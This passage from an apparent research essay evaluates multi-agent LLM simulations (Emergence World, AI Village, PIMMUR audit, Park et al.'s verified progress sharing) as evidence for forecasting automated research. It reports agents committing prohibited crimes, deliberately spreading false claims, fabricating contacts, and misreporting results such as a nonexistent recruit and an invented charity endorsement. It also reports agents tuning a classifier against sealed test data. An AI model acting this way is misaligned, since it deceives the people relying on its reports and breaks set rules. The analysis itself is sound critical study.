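A newer set of simulations has much better records. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Each of the first four towns used a single model for all its agents, and the fifth used a mixture. The agents had roles such as scientist or conflict mediator and more than 120 tools, and they died if their energy reached zero. They could propose and vote on laws. They could also punch each other, steal and set fire to buildings, although the rules prohibited all three.

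The researchers logged every tool call in a database, so survival and crime are counted outcomes. For deception, they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, review all 70,489 actions and flag suspicious ones, then checked the flags against the ledger and other records. The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's own web report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Model running the town | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes | Flags for deception | Flags confirmed as deception |
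|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 29 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 16 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | 3 | 352 | 28 | 12 |

This audit is the most useful part of the study for judging labelled outcomes. Of 81 flags, the researchers confirmed 39 and could not verify 17. Another 14 were false alarms, often because an agent had truthfully accused someone of theft or arson and the model flagged the accusation as a lie. The remaining 11 came from experiments in which Claude agents openly planned to spread false claims and see who believed them. The flag count also overstated the number of incidents, because an agent who told the same lie to five others received five flags. The 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes. Project Sid's job labels were not audited this way, and there is no reason to assume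 they were more accurate.

Agents also talked about deals far more than they completed them. In the Grok town they made about 25 offers to buy votes, but across all five towns Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed trades. One involved no money, and in the other the recipient gave the money back. In the mixed town, agents proposed adding a new resident called Lux. The language model that administered the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, and the survivors spent days on a welcome protocol and published a letter to Lux, who never existed. Anyone relying on the town's documents would have reported that the recruitment succeeded.

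Human labels can conflict with the counts too. Akkil and colleagues gave the GPT-5-mini town the overall label "dysfunction". Their rubric limits that label to towns whose population is intact, but all ten of this town's agents had died. The counts can also disagree with each other. Emergence AI reports 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and neither source explains the difference.

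One episode resembles automated research but was reported without a measured outcome. On day 12, a Claude agent called Lovely published an analysis of 2,110 logged tool calls, with four predictions and a probability for each. The post cited four earlier papers from inside the simulation, one of them by the town's other Claude agent, and Akkil and colleagues describe the pair as a self-organized research program. They deliberately don't rely on the post's numbers, and they don't report whether the predictions came true. They could have scored the predictions against the town's database, which records what happened next. Without that score, the episode shows only that Claude can write something in the form of a research paper, which was already known.

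The number of new tools is the closest thing to a count of useful inventions. Agents could write code for a tool, get the town to approve it and make it available to everyone. Agents across the five towns added two. Those in the Claude town cast 332 votes and passed 32 new constitutional articles, but added only one tool, which was used six times. No one had set the agents a research problem, so this isn't a fair test of their research ability, but it suggests that a busy institution may produce very little.

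### Do the towns differ by more than chance?

The simulations had "wildly different outcomes", as Fortune reported, but it is harder to establish whether the models caused the differences. Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times", without saying how many, and published figures for one representative run of each. They say the broad pattern was the same every time, and they make no statistical claims about the models.

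The meaningful sample size is the number of times the researchers ran the town, not the number of agents, because the ten agents in a town affect one another. In the Grok town, one agent punched another, who hit back immediately, and within 90 minutes a third had started stealing. A single early punch can lead to dozens of later crimes, so those crimes are not independent observations.

Suppose two towns had been run three times each, and every run of one had more crimes than every run of the other. If the model made no difference, the chance of this result would still be 10%, because it occurs in 2 of the 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. With five runs each, the chance would be 2 in 252, or about 0.8%. With only one published run of each town, we can't distinguish an effect of the model from chance variation between runs.

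The difference between zero crimes and 683 is so large, and by the researchers' account so consistent, that it probably reflects the models. The smaller differences could easily be noise, and so could the apparent tendency of agents to adapt to their neighbours. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, filling three of the ten roles. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the mixed town, while a third committed three. With so few agents, one unusual agent's behaviour can be mistaken for the influence of the whole society.

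### The AI Village as a field site

The AI Village gives its agents real tasks. AI Digest, a research project, has run it since April 2025, starting with four agents. Each agent has its own computer, an email account, and access to the internet and a group chat. The team sets a new goal every week or so. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, by mid-2026 the Village had over 15 agents working 20 hours a week, at a cost of around $10,000 a month.

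The agents deal with the outside world, so many of the results are counts of money or people, and an agent can't create a donation by describing one. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* lists $2,000 raised for charity, 23 people at a park event, $200 in merchandise sales and 98 newsletter subscribers.

Still, a count can measure the wrong thing. In 2026 the team repeated the fundraiser with much more capable models, and the agents raised only $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) explains that most donors in 2025 had been viewers who enjoyed chatting with the agents. By 2026 the chat was closed to humans and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty, so the smaller total doesn't show that AI had become worse at fundraising. During the same fundraiser, Claude Opus joined a small blogging site for agents and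 wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments, a count that measures only how much text an agent can produce.

The agents' accounts of their own work are worse. They built a website where people could check whether they qualified for benefits and offered it to the charity Heifer International, which politely declined. Kozobarich describes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* how the agents treated this reply as an endorsement, stored it in memory and repeated it to others. They eventually told people that Heifer's staff used the tool to check the eligibility of over 100 million people.

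The Village has also attempted research. AI Digest's *Research Robots* recounts how, in 2025, the agents had to design and run an experiment on human subjects. They planned for 126 participants divided among 18 conditions, and recruited 39 in 30 hours of work. AI Digest notes that when Claude Opus exported the data, it turned out the agents had never assigned anyone to a condition, so the planned analysis was impossible. The participant count made the project look about a third complete, but it had almost no value as an experiment.

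AI Digest's *Perform novel research!* (2026) summarizes a later week of research in which some of the Village agents reported that two kinds of failure in collaborative work caused the same 13% loss of performance. The agents ran the study and wrote it up themselves, so a forecaster would need to check their code and data before treating the 13% as a counted outcome.

Tekofsky calls the Village's results existence proofs because the team has no control group and only one long-running copy of most models. Kozobarich compares the Village to a field site. Fieldwork is good at revealing things nobody thought to measure, and the Village has revealed several that bear on research teams. OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, the other agents treated it as real, and the group wasted more than eight hours. In a contest to win games, by contrast, agents announced which games they were beating,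 others switched to those games, and the ones that copied did better than they would have alone. When the team reran the contest without the group chat, the agents stuck with whatever game they had started.

Together with Altera's remark about communication, these cases suggest that agents do better when they share results they can try for themselves, and worse when they share claims that nobody checks. This is a plausible hypothesis about research teams and is worth testing.

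Tekofsky also mentions that when the team gave a Village goal to a single agent, that agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village. This is only weak evidence that the extra agents contributed almost nothing, because there were few trials, the Village mixes strong models with weak ones that distract them, and Tekofsky gives no scores.

A narrated outcome like this can suggest a hypothesis, but it provides no number to use in a forecast of research speed. For example, nobody can calculate a parallelization exponent from "about as effective" or "the agents became farmers and guards".

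## Second check: did the experimental design produce the result?

Researchers can count an outcome correctly and still learn little from it if they told the agents to produce it. If a prompt tells every agent to take whichever job its neighbours aren't doing, the agents would divide the labour and a program could count the jobs exactly, but the experiment would only test whether language models follow instructions.

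A design can also reveal the expected result to the agents without instructing them to produce it. Language models are trained on a great deal of social science, so an agent may recognize a classic experiment from its rules and reproduce the published result.

### When the agents know the experiment

Researchers have argued most directly about whether the design produced the result in the case of the naming game, which tests whether a group can agree on a word without a leader. A program repeatedly pairs agents at random, and each agent picks a letter such as F or J. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. In 2025, a team from London and Copenhagen reported that whole populations of language-model agents settled on one convention, although no agent saw what the population was choosing overall.

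Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might be replaying findings from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the setup resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most of the models recognized a coordination game and advised repeating whatever had just worked. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg note that people have the same problem, since economics students reach the equilibrium in such games more often than other people do.

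*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), by the original team, answers that knowing the game doesn't tell an agent which letter will win. The team also asked models how many players there were, and every model assumed two. If each pair had kept the first letter it matched on, as the models recommended, the population would have stayed divided among several conventions.

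Their best evidence comes from populations that had already agreed on a convention. When the researchers added a small minority committed to a different one, the others eventually switched to it, whereas an agent following the textbook strategy would have kept the established one. Some populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned their convention even without such a minority.

The reply is convincing about which convention wins, but less so about agents agreeing at all, since the prompt rewards matching and a model that recognizes the game will try to match. Flint Ashery and colleagues also concede that recognition may spoil other experiments, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer. When the researchers informally questioned models about that game in early 2024, most gave the published literature as the basis for their choices.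 Recognition probably distorts results most in experiments like the ultimatum game, where the literature describes a definite outcome.

### An audit of 576 studies

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) shows how common these problems are. It audits 576 simulation studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026, checking each study against the six principles that PIMMUR stands for. In the table, the middle column covers 22 studies of "collaboration and division of labor", and the last column covers 10 studies of open-ended agent societies.

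| Principle | What it requires | All studies that pass | Division of labour | Open-ended societies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% | 90.9% | 100% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures the researchers supply | 92.6% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% | 94.4% | 100% |
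| Minimal control | Prompts don't push agents towards the result | 46.7% | 27.8% | 37.5% |
| Unawareness | Models can't infer the study's aim from its prompts | 37.7% | 61.1% | 87.5% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the result with data on real people | 36.1% | 14.3% | 0% |

Of the studies, 91.1% broke at least one principle, and only 14 clearly satisfied all six. The auditors treat these pass rates as upper bounds because they left out any study that didn't report enough to be judged on a principle. The percentages in the last two columns are based on very few studies; 27.8%, for example, is 5 out of 18.

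To test for recognition, the auditors gave each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the experiment was about. The models identified the aim in 65.2% of cases. Models from the GPT-4o generation did so in 50.8% of cases in an earlier pilot. The auditors conclude that the problem gets worse as models improve. This is plausible, but the pilot covered a different and much smaller set of 39 papers, so some of the increase may come from the choice of studies.

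To check for steering, the auditors asked the same six models whether each study's prompts contained anything that pushed agents towards the behaviour under study. The models flagged 50.6% of the prompts on average, but their rates varied widely, with GPT-5.6 flagging 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. The auditors also compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations. Agreement was moderate, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models tended to count a personality description as steering when the human judges did not.

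The true share of steered studies is therefore uncertain, but all six models flagged the division-of-labour studies often. On average they flagged 68.5% of those studies' prompts, and even Gemini, the most lenient, flagged half. This is probably because researchers who want to see agents collaborate tend to give them jobs and tell them to cooperate. A forecaster who reads that agents "organized themselves" should first check the prompts for such instructions.

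### Three results, with and without the fault

A faulty prompt may not have caused the result, so the auditors repeated five published experiments in both their original form and a corrected one. They chose studies with released code in which the agents were either steered or able to recognize the experiment, so we can't use these five to estimate what share of the whole literature would fail. The reproductions also used older models, such as gpt-3.5-turbo and Llama 3 70B.

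In one experiment on fake news, thirty agents talked to each other for 20 rounds after two of them had received a false story. The original prompt told the agents that humans often exhibit confirmation bias and that they "should demonstrate a similar tendency". With this instruction, an average of 56.1% of agents believed the story at the end, compared with 32.8% without it. The gap was still 16 points after the auditors reworded the prompts, so the exact phrasing was not responsible. A large part of what looked like a social process came from one line of the prompt. Without that line, agents often asked for independent verification and rejected some false scientific claims within five rounds.

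The second experiment tested social balance, the theory that people avoid awkward triangles of friends and enemies, for example by dropping one of two friends who hate each other. In the original version, three agents learned from the program who liked whom, and each chose whether its new opinion of another would be positive or negative. In the corrected version, the agents had personalities, learned about each other's relationships by talking, and described their opinions in their own words. The share of balanced triangles fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.

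The auditors introduced the changes in steps, and the largest drop came from hiding the relationship labels. The new version also measured opinions differently, with a program that scored the sentiment of the agents' descriptions, but this change made almost no difference on its own, so noisy scoring is unlikely to explain the drop. In the original version, agents had often cited the theory of social balance in their reasoning, which is better evidence that recognition affected their behavior than a quiz result is. In the corrected version, an agent whose two friends were enemies typically remarked on this and stayed friends with both.

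The result of the network growth experiment held up. Agents joined a social network one at a time, and each chose up to three friends. In the original study they could see how many friends everyone already had, and a few agents became extremely popular, as happens in many real networks. The auditors suspected that showing these numbers had revealed the theory being tested, so they hid them and had each newcomer chat with every existing member before choosing. Popularity was still very unequal, and the difference between the two distributions was well within chance. With only 300 agents per network, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference, but the pattern clearly didn't depend on the visible friend counts.

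### The same persona in prose and in bullet points

Even a prompt that contains no steering and no famous experiment can determine the result through details nobody thought were important. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested this with ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

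Both agents received the same persona, a strategic player who maximizes long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written as a short paragraph and 23.0% of the time when it was written as a bulleted list. The wording also differed slightly, since the list ends with a separate instruction to stay strategic and competitive, but few researchers would expect such a change to matter.

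Ye and colleagues ran each version 30 times on four models. They also varied the description of the game, for example by calling defection "exploiting" the other person, and how the prompt presented earlier rounds. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
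|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Presentation of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout hardly matters. The size of the effect also depended on whether the opponent was another agent or followed fixed rules. Against fixed-rule opponents, switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points, about a third of the effect when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Presumably, one agent's defection provoked the other's. The effect was also larger between two agents for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek.

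The team's other simulation was a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. When the personas were changed from bullet points to prose, GPT-5.2 agents still took the same kind of action, such as posting or replying, 99.7% of the time. But they directed their replies and reposts at the same target only 55.1% of the time, and they interacted more with agents who disagreed with them. The echo chamber weakened noticeably. On the same measure, it weakened slightly with Gemini and didn't change significantly with the other two models.

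*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper, is by the same team and uses the same two simulations, so it is not independent confirmation. The two papers' results for the social network also conflict. For GPT-5.2, the earlier paper reports that the number of posts an agent sees affects the echo chamber, but how often agents are active does not. The later paper reports the opposite. So even a robustness test with 30 runs per condition may need repeating.

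Defenders of simulations can reply that every empirical method is sensitive to how researchers use it. Ye and colleagues agree, but point out that other fields have routines for handling this, such as rerunning an analysis with every reasonable set of choices. For simulations, they propose TRAILS, a list of 13 things to vary. Five concern how the prompt presents the simulation, such as format and wording. The other eight concern the simulation itself, such as the model, the agents' memory and the network that connects them.

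Sensitivity to a design choice means different things in the two groups. If an echo chamber forms only when like-minded agents start out connected, the researchers have learned when echo chambers form, but one that forms only when the personas are in bullet points is a result of how the prompt was formatted.

### How small faults become group results

*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) explains in general terms how a model's quirks turn into findings about a society. A quirk, such as a tendency to agree, becomes a habit of each agent. The agents pass its effects to each other through conversation and shared memory, until the whole population shows a pattern that looks social. The micro-to-macro validity gap is the gap between producing a plausible pattern and having evidence that the right process produced it.

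The original fault can grow as agents interact, as it did between two GPT-5.2 players. It can also pull all the agents towards the model's default opinion. This second case is harder to notice because every run reaches the same result, which makes the result look reliable. Repeating a simulation can reveal random variation between runs but not a bias they all share.

In their review, Taillandier and colleagues propose a test for whether interaction between agents contributed to a result. Researchers replace each agent with a simple program that makes each choice as often as the agent did but ignores the others. If the population still shows the same pattern, the agents' conversations didn't explain it. Project Sid's comparison with villagers who lacked a social module was a rough version of this test. The review reports no results from the test.

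### Which faults matter for an AI organization

Most of these criticisms assume that the agents stand in for people. *The PIMMUR Principles* excludes studies of how a group of machines behaves when the group needn't resemble a human one, as well as studies of teams doing tasks such as coding and mathematics. So a forecaster can't dismiss a simulation just because it is among the 91.1%, and has to consider each fault separately.

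A poor match with human data mostly doesn't matter, though much of the debate about simulations is over how good that match is. Defenders of simulations have some impressive results. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on 70 experiments in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in how strongly people responded to different treatments, after a correction for measurement error. Laypeople predicted 84%. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* makes the critics' case that accurate predictions don't make simulated subjects a substitute for real ones.

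Neither side's evidence helps much in estimating how fast a group of agents would do research. Anthis and colleagues list "alienness" as a challenge for simulation, meaning that a model may give humanlike answers through a process unlike a human's. This is not a drawback when simulating a laboratory of AI agents. Human data matter again only if a forecaster wants to apply a number measured on human teams, such as their parallelization exponent, to agents.

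Identical agents are a flaw in a model of people. Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with humans in a number-guessing game. Both favoured answers such as 33 and 50, but GPT-4 chose the numbers in between much less often. Anthis and colleagues think researchers can restore much of the missing variety. One team did so by giving each agent the transcript of a long interview with a real person. These agents predicted those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

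For an AI organization, the same correction could make the simulation worse. Giving each copy of a model a life story and a random personality, as the PIMMUR auditors did in their corrected experiments, would add diversity that the organization doesn't have. If the copies' similarity harms the research, a good simulation should reproduce that harm. Wu and colleagues also caution that groups of uniform agents often settle into outcomes that a modeller could have calculated without a simulation.

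Steering still matters, even though an AI company will also write prompts for its agents. In another of the reproduced experiments, 15 agents passed a message down a chain. The original prompt told them to do so "as accurately as possible", and without those words the message drifted from its original meaning faster. The auditors count the instruction as a fault because people spreading rumours don't receive one like it. But a research manager might well give that instruction, and a simulation that left it out would underestimate how well the team communicates.

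This check depends on whether the agents' instructions describe the work or the result. "Check a colleague's code before using it" describes work, and a team that follows it may or may not make progress. "Form a productive research community" comes close to describing the result. The check also depends on what the researchers claim. If they assign roles to their agents, they can report how well the team performs with those roles, but not that the roles emerged.

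Recognition also remains a problem, but here the danger is that agents recognise how the story is supposed to end. It does no harm for them to recognise that they are doing research, since agents in a real laboratory would too. But models are trained on many accounts of scientific communities that form schools, argue and then make a breakthrough. If the only evidence in a simulation is what agents write, they can reproduce this whole sequence without discovering anything. Even Anthis and colleagues, who are optimistic about simulation, warn that models may shift their output towards the results that researchers seem to want. They suggest asking the model to predict behaviour as an outside expert instead of playing a character, but that helps only with predictions about people, and a forecaster of automated research needs agents that do the research.

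Sensitivity to prompt layout also matters, because a forecast shouldn't depend on whether the prompt uses bullet points. But a company would try many prompts and keep those that worked best, so the average over all reasonable prompts may underestimate what its agents could do. The range of results and the best result are both worth knowing, but researchers need to confirm the best prompt's advantage on fresh runs, because it may have been luck.

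Rules about who acts when, and what each agent knows at the start, belong in the same category. Li and Tao argue that these can dominate a simulation's results even though researchers treat them as implementation details. In a laboratory, the equivalents would be who gets to run the next experiment and who sees its results, which could greatly affect progress.

### Running the check

The field has no agreed procedure for any of this, as *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* complains. But these studies suggest a short one that would catch most of the faults described here. It takes a researcher with the code five steps:

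1. Remove the steering line. The PIMMUR auditors' rule is to look for any instruction that the program could run without but the reported pattern probably could not. Running the simulation with the opposite instruction as well shows how much control the line has.
2. Reword the rest. The content should stay the same while the layout, the names and the order of instructions change. This is also a good time to show the prompts to a fresh model and ask what the experiment is about. If it guesses correctly, swapping a few words won't help, and the researcher should remove whatever gives the aim away, such as direct questions about the behaviour under study.
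3. Change the model. Results from one family of models can't support a claim about agents in general. For a forecast, the set should include the strongest model available.
4. Repeat every version. As with Emergence AI's towns, the number of runs matters here, not the number of agents. Ye and colleagues used 30 runs per version, while the fake-news reproduction had only three for each story.
5. Compare the versions. A change in the result is meaningful only if it is large relative to the differences between runs of the same version. Agents that can't communicate make a useful extra version, because they show what would have happened without any society.

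Testing every combination of design choices soon becomes expensive. Ye and colleagues recommend starting with the choices most closely tied to the claim. For a claim about division of labour, those would be the goals and roles in the prompt and what each agent learns about the others' work. A reader who can't rerun anything can still check the published prompts for lines that steer the agents and ask a few models to guess the experiment's aim, which takes minutes. If the researchers haven't published their prompts, a forecaster should treat the result as untested.

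## Third check: did the agents have a task that could be scored?

Agents in Smallville can't fail at their jobs because the program doesn't check their work. For example, John Lin runs the pharmacy, but nothing checks whether his customers get the right medicine. AI researchers can fail, and a group that can detect its failures will work very differently from one that can't.

To measure what a group of agents achieved, experimenters need a verifier, which is a program or test that scores a result without relying on the agents' own account of it. If the agents can also use the verifier while they work, it changes what the group can achieve.

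### How scores let discoveries accumulate

Suppose a problem takes three improvements, each building on the one before, and two agents work on it. They would need different amounts of time for each step:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A alone | 1 hour | 6 hours | 2 hours | 9 hours |
| Agent B alone | 5 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Both, sharing each improvement | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |

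*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) describes verified progress sharing, in which agents can adopt each other's improvements as soon as a verifier confirms them. If two agents share progress this way, they finish after four hours, whereas the faster one finishes after nine if they work separately. The team is from Berkeley and Microsoft and is not the one that built Smallville. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that teams help most when a task splits into separate parts, but verified progress sharing works without such a split.

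The comparison has a standard notation. Best@k is the best result among k agents that work without contact, and team@k is the result of k agents that communicate while they work. If X_ij is the time agent i needs for step j, and there are m steps, the finishing times are:

best@k: min over i of (X_i1 + X_i2 + … + X_im)

team@k: (min over i of X_i1) + (min over i of X_i2) + … + (min over i of X_im)

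Park and colleagues analyze the case in which every agent has the same constant chance per hour of finding the next improvement. In this model, the team is never slower than separate agents, and its lead grows with the number of steps. With five agents, 30 steps, and half the time that one agent would need on average, the team almost always finishes, while the chance that any of five separate agents does is below 2%.

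This is an idealization. The agents adopt discoveries without spending any time and then search independently, so doubling the team halves its time, which is a parallelization exponent of 1. The advantage disappears if a score arrives only at the end, because there is then effectively one step and the two formulas are the same. And if five agents copy each other so closely that they carry out only two different searches, they are no faster than a team of two.

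*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) describes a working version of this kind of sharing. Several researchers each run a team of agents, and the teams share a wiki. For each problem, the wiki holds the best formally verified solution so far, partial proofs that compile in the proof checker Lean, and reviewed notes on which ideas are promising and which are dead ends. Any new run can start from the best solution. Every four hours the teams hold a conference on a shared forum to discuss conjectures, but they don't rely on anything posted there until someone has verified it independently.

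The same arrangement goes wrong when other language models replace the proof checker. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) set agents to work on an open problem about how much erased communication a code can survive. Three models judged every claimed proof, and all three had to approve it. In 10 of the 12 cases that reached them, approval was impossible because one judge returned an error or an unreadable answer, which the program recorded as a rejection. In three cases the Gemini judge approved a claimed solution that the GPT judge rejected, so the system would have announced a solution each time if Gemini had been its only judge.

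The agents' shared library suffered as well. Of the 93 lemmas they added, 24 came from reviews of rejected arguments. One was a reviewer's correction to some arithmetic, which the library presented as an established fact about the problem. About 12% of the library's answers to later queries cited at least one lemma of this sort. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether this did harm, and they ran the agents only three times, on one problem. But after 186 hours and $5,694 in costs, the agents had made no progress on it.

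### Three and five agents with a shared log

To test whether communication helps, Park and colleagues started identical agents at the same time in the same workspace, with no roles and no manager. The agents wrote their findings, failures and scores to shared files. Each agent had to begin with an approach that no other agent had claimed. It could adopt another agent's approach if that approach had clearly beaten its own on a measured result, but it had to keep one real difference.

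These instructions describe the work and not the result, so they pass the second check. The prompt for team members also contains general advice, such as never to stop early and to try something structurally different after three attempts without improvement. If the solo agents didn't get that advice, some of the difference between the groups may come from it rather than communication.

The first test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public puzzle games that come without instructions. The agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to work out the rules by playing. Each game has 6 to 10 levels, and clearing a level gives an agent evidence that it has learned something. The researchers ran a single agent 64 times on each game, and teams of each size 20 times.

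| Number of agents | Games solved by independent agents (best@k) | Games solved by a team (team@k) | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The percentages are averages over 25 games, and the teams of five never solved 21 of them. Two games account for nearly nine tenths of the teams' lead over five independent agents. On LP85, all 64 solo runs failed and 65% of the teams succeeded. On FT09, the success rate was 40% for five independent agents and 100% for the team. The averages therefore don't establish that five agents who talk generally perform as well as 33 who don't, or that the advantage of talking grows with team size.

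The figure of 33 also depends heavily on two solo runs. On each of the other two games that teams of five solved, only one of the 64 solo runs succeeded. If either of those runs had failed, it would have taken all 64 independent agents to match the team. If one more solo run had succeeded on either game, about 26 would have been enough.

The number of levels cleared is better evidence that the benefit is widespread. Teams of five cleared more levels than five independent agents on 18 of the 25 games. On each of the other seven, they cleared fewer, but by less than one level on average.

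Communicating agents did worse than independent ones below about 400,000 output tokens per agent. Park and colleagues also took two games on which teams did well and split one agent's budget of moves among five communicating agents. On both games, the team then did worse than a single agent with the whole budget. The program also made agents that were ahead wait for their teammates to catch up. The experiment did not count this waiting as a drawback of coordination, but it would reduce serial speed in a real laboratory.

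### Packing tiles and shrinking a classifier

Park and colleagues then moved to tasks that look more like research. In the first, agents wrote a program that packs up to 10,000 irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. A scorer reported the average share of the rectangle that the tiles filled on 70 hidden cases, and the agents could submit as often as they liked. In the second, the agents trained a program to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with at least 99.4% accuracy, using as few bytes as possible for the program.

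| Task | Communicating agents | Independent agents | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, Sonnet 4.6, 3 hours | 0.945 (best of 20 teams of three) | 0.883 (best of 60) | 0.894 |
| Packing, Opus 4.6, up to 72 hours | 0.922 (best of 2 teams of four) | 0.893 (best of 12) | 0.894 |
| Packing, Sonnet 4.6, up to 72 hours | 0.910 (best of 2 teams of four) | 0.891 (best of 12) | 0.894 |
| Digit classifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, 96 hours | 1,957 bytes (1 team of four) | 3,160 bytes (best of 4) | 2,461 bytes |

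The three-hour packing result is the most informative because both sides used 60 agents for the same length of time. The longer runs scored lower than the three-hour ones, probably because only two teams took part and neither was as lucky as the best of 20.

The log of the winning packing run shows what the agents gained from each other. One agent suggested placing each tile where it would touch the most occupied cells. Its own version was slow, and for half an hour the score barely moved. A second agent rebuilt the method from the message, without reading the code, and eventually took the score past 0.90. A third agent counted the walls of the box as occupied cells too, and after some refinement the program reached 0.945. The explanations in the log were useful as well as the scores, since the first agent's scores gave the others little reason to copy its method.

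The classifier result is striking but comes from a single team. The team trailed the independent agents for about the first hour. Then one agent found a design that reuses the same small layer nine times, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes and began improving different parts of it. The human record of 2,461 bytes is the researchers' own compressed version of an open-source model and was not set in a contest under these rules.

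The agents could also check candidates against the sealed test images, though they saw only the overall accuracy. They tried variants until one passed, and the final classifier makes 59 mistakes, one under the limit of 60. On new digits it might fall just short of 99.4%. The independent agents could do the same, so this doesn't undermine the comparison, but it shows how a group with a verifier can end up fitting its work to the verifier.

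### The same agents with poor feedback

Communication made no clear difference to how well two agents did on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. One Sonnet 4.6 agent completed 52.5% of the tasks. Two communicating agents completed 60.7%, and when two worked separately, at least one succeeded on 62.4%. The last two results differ by about one and a half tasks.

These tasks have a verifier, but it runs only after the agents have finished. Until then, the agents have only the checks included in the task, and some of those are misleading. In a task about setting up a mailing list, for example, the visible test checks that people can subscribe but not that they receive announcements, so an agent that looks ahead of its colleague on this test may be behind.

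Grading, as well as feedback, could explain the result, because the official grader credited the separate agents if either one succeeded, whereas the team had to agree on one final state. Park and colleagues ran only two team trials and treat the result as descriptive. Still, it suggests that in any simulation it matters whether agents see their score while they can still use it to improve their work. Researchers can use a score computed afterwards to measure how the group did, but the agents can't build on it.

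### A hundred agents as individuals, small teams or one crowd

Takeoff forecasters care about teams much larger than five. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using 100 agents: all working alone, in ten separate teams of ten, or in one team. In the first two cases, only the best result counted. The 12 tasks included writing fast code for graphics processors, completing proofs in Lean and locating the source of groundwater pollution. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, for 12 hours, except on a task about attacking a web browser, where they had six. Team members had no roles and could read and post to a forum at any time.

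The ten teams beat the best of 100 single agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They scored 27% higher on average, but much of that gain comes from one task, formalizing a mathematical theorem, where their score was nearly three times as high. Without that task, the average gain is about 12%. Ten teams of ten also beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues ran such large teams, by 8% to 30%. On two of those tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 single agents.

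They explain this with a formula for the best score that a total of B agents can expect when they form teams of k:

expected best score ≈ μ_k + σ_k × √(2 ln(B/k))

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of scores for teams of size k, and B/k is the number of teams. The first term is higher when teams score well on average. The second grows with the number of teams, because the best of several results is usually well above the average.

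In one task, Graph Node Classification, agents trained a model to label the points of a network and received a score out of 100. With 100 agents, the formula gives:

| | 100 single agents | Ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, μ | 52.1 | 79.0 |
| Standard deviation, σ | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| √(2 ln(B/k)) | 3.03 | 2.15 |
| Expected best by the formula | 87.9 | 97.2 |
| Expected best with the exact multiplier | 81.7 | 92.1 |
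| Measured best | 81.5 | 95.1 |

The square-root approximation is too high for small numbers of tries. For normally distributed scores, the exact multipliers are 2.51 for 100 tries and 1.54 for ten. Using them brings the estimate for single agents very close to the measured result, but changes the estimate for teams from slightly too high to slightly too low.

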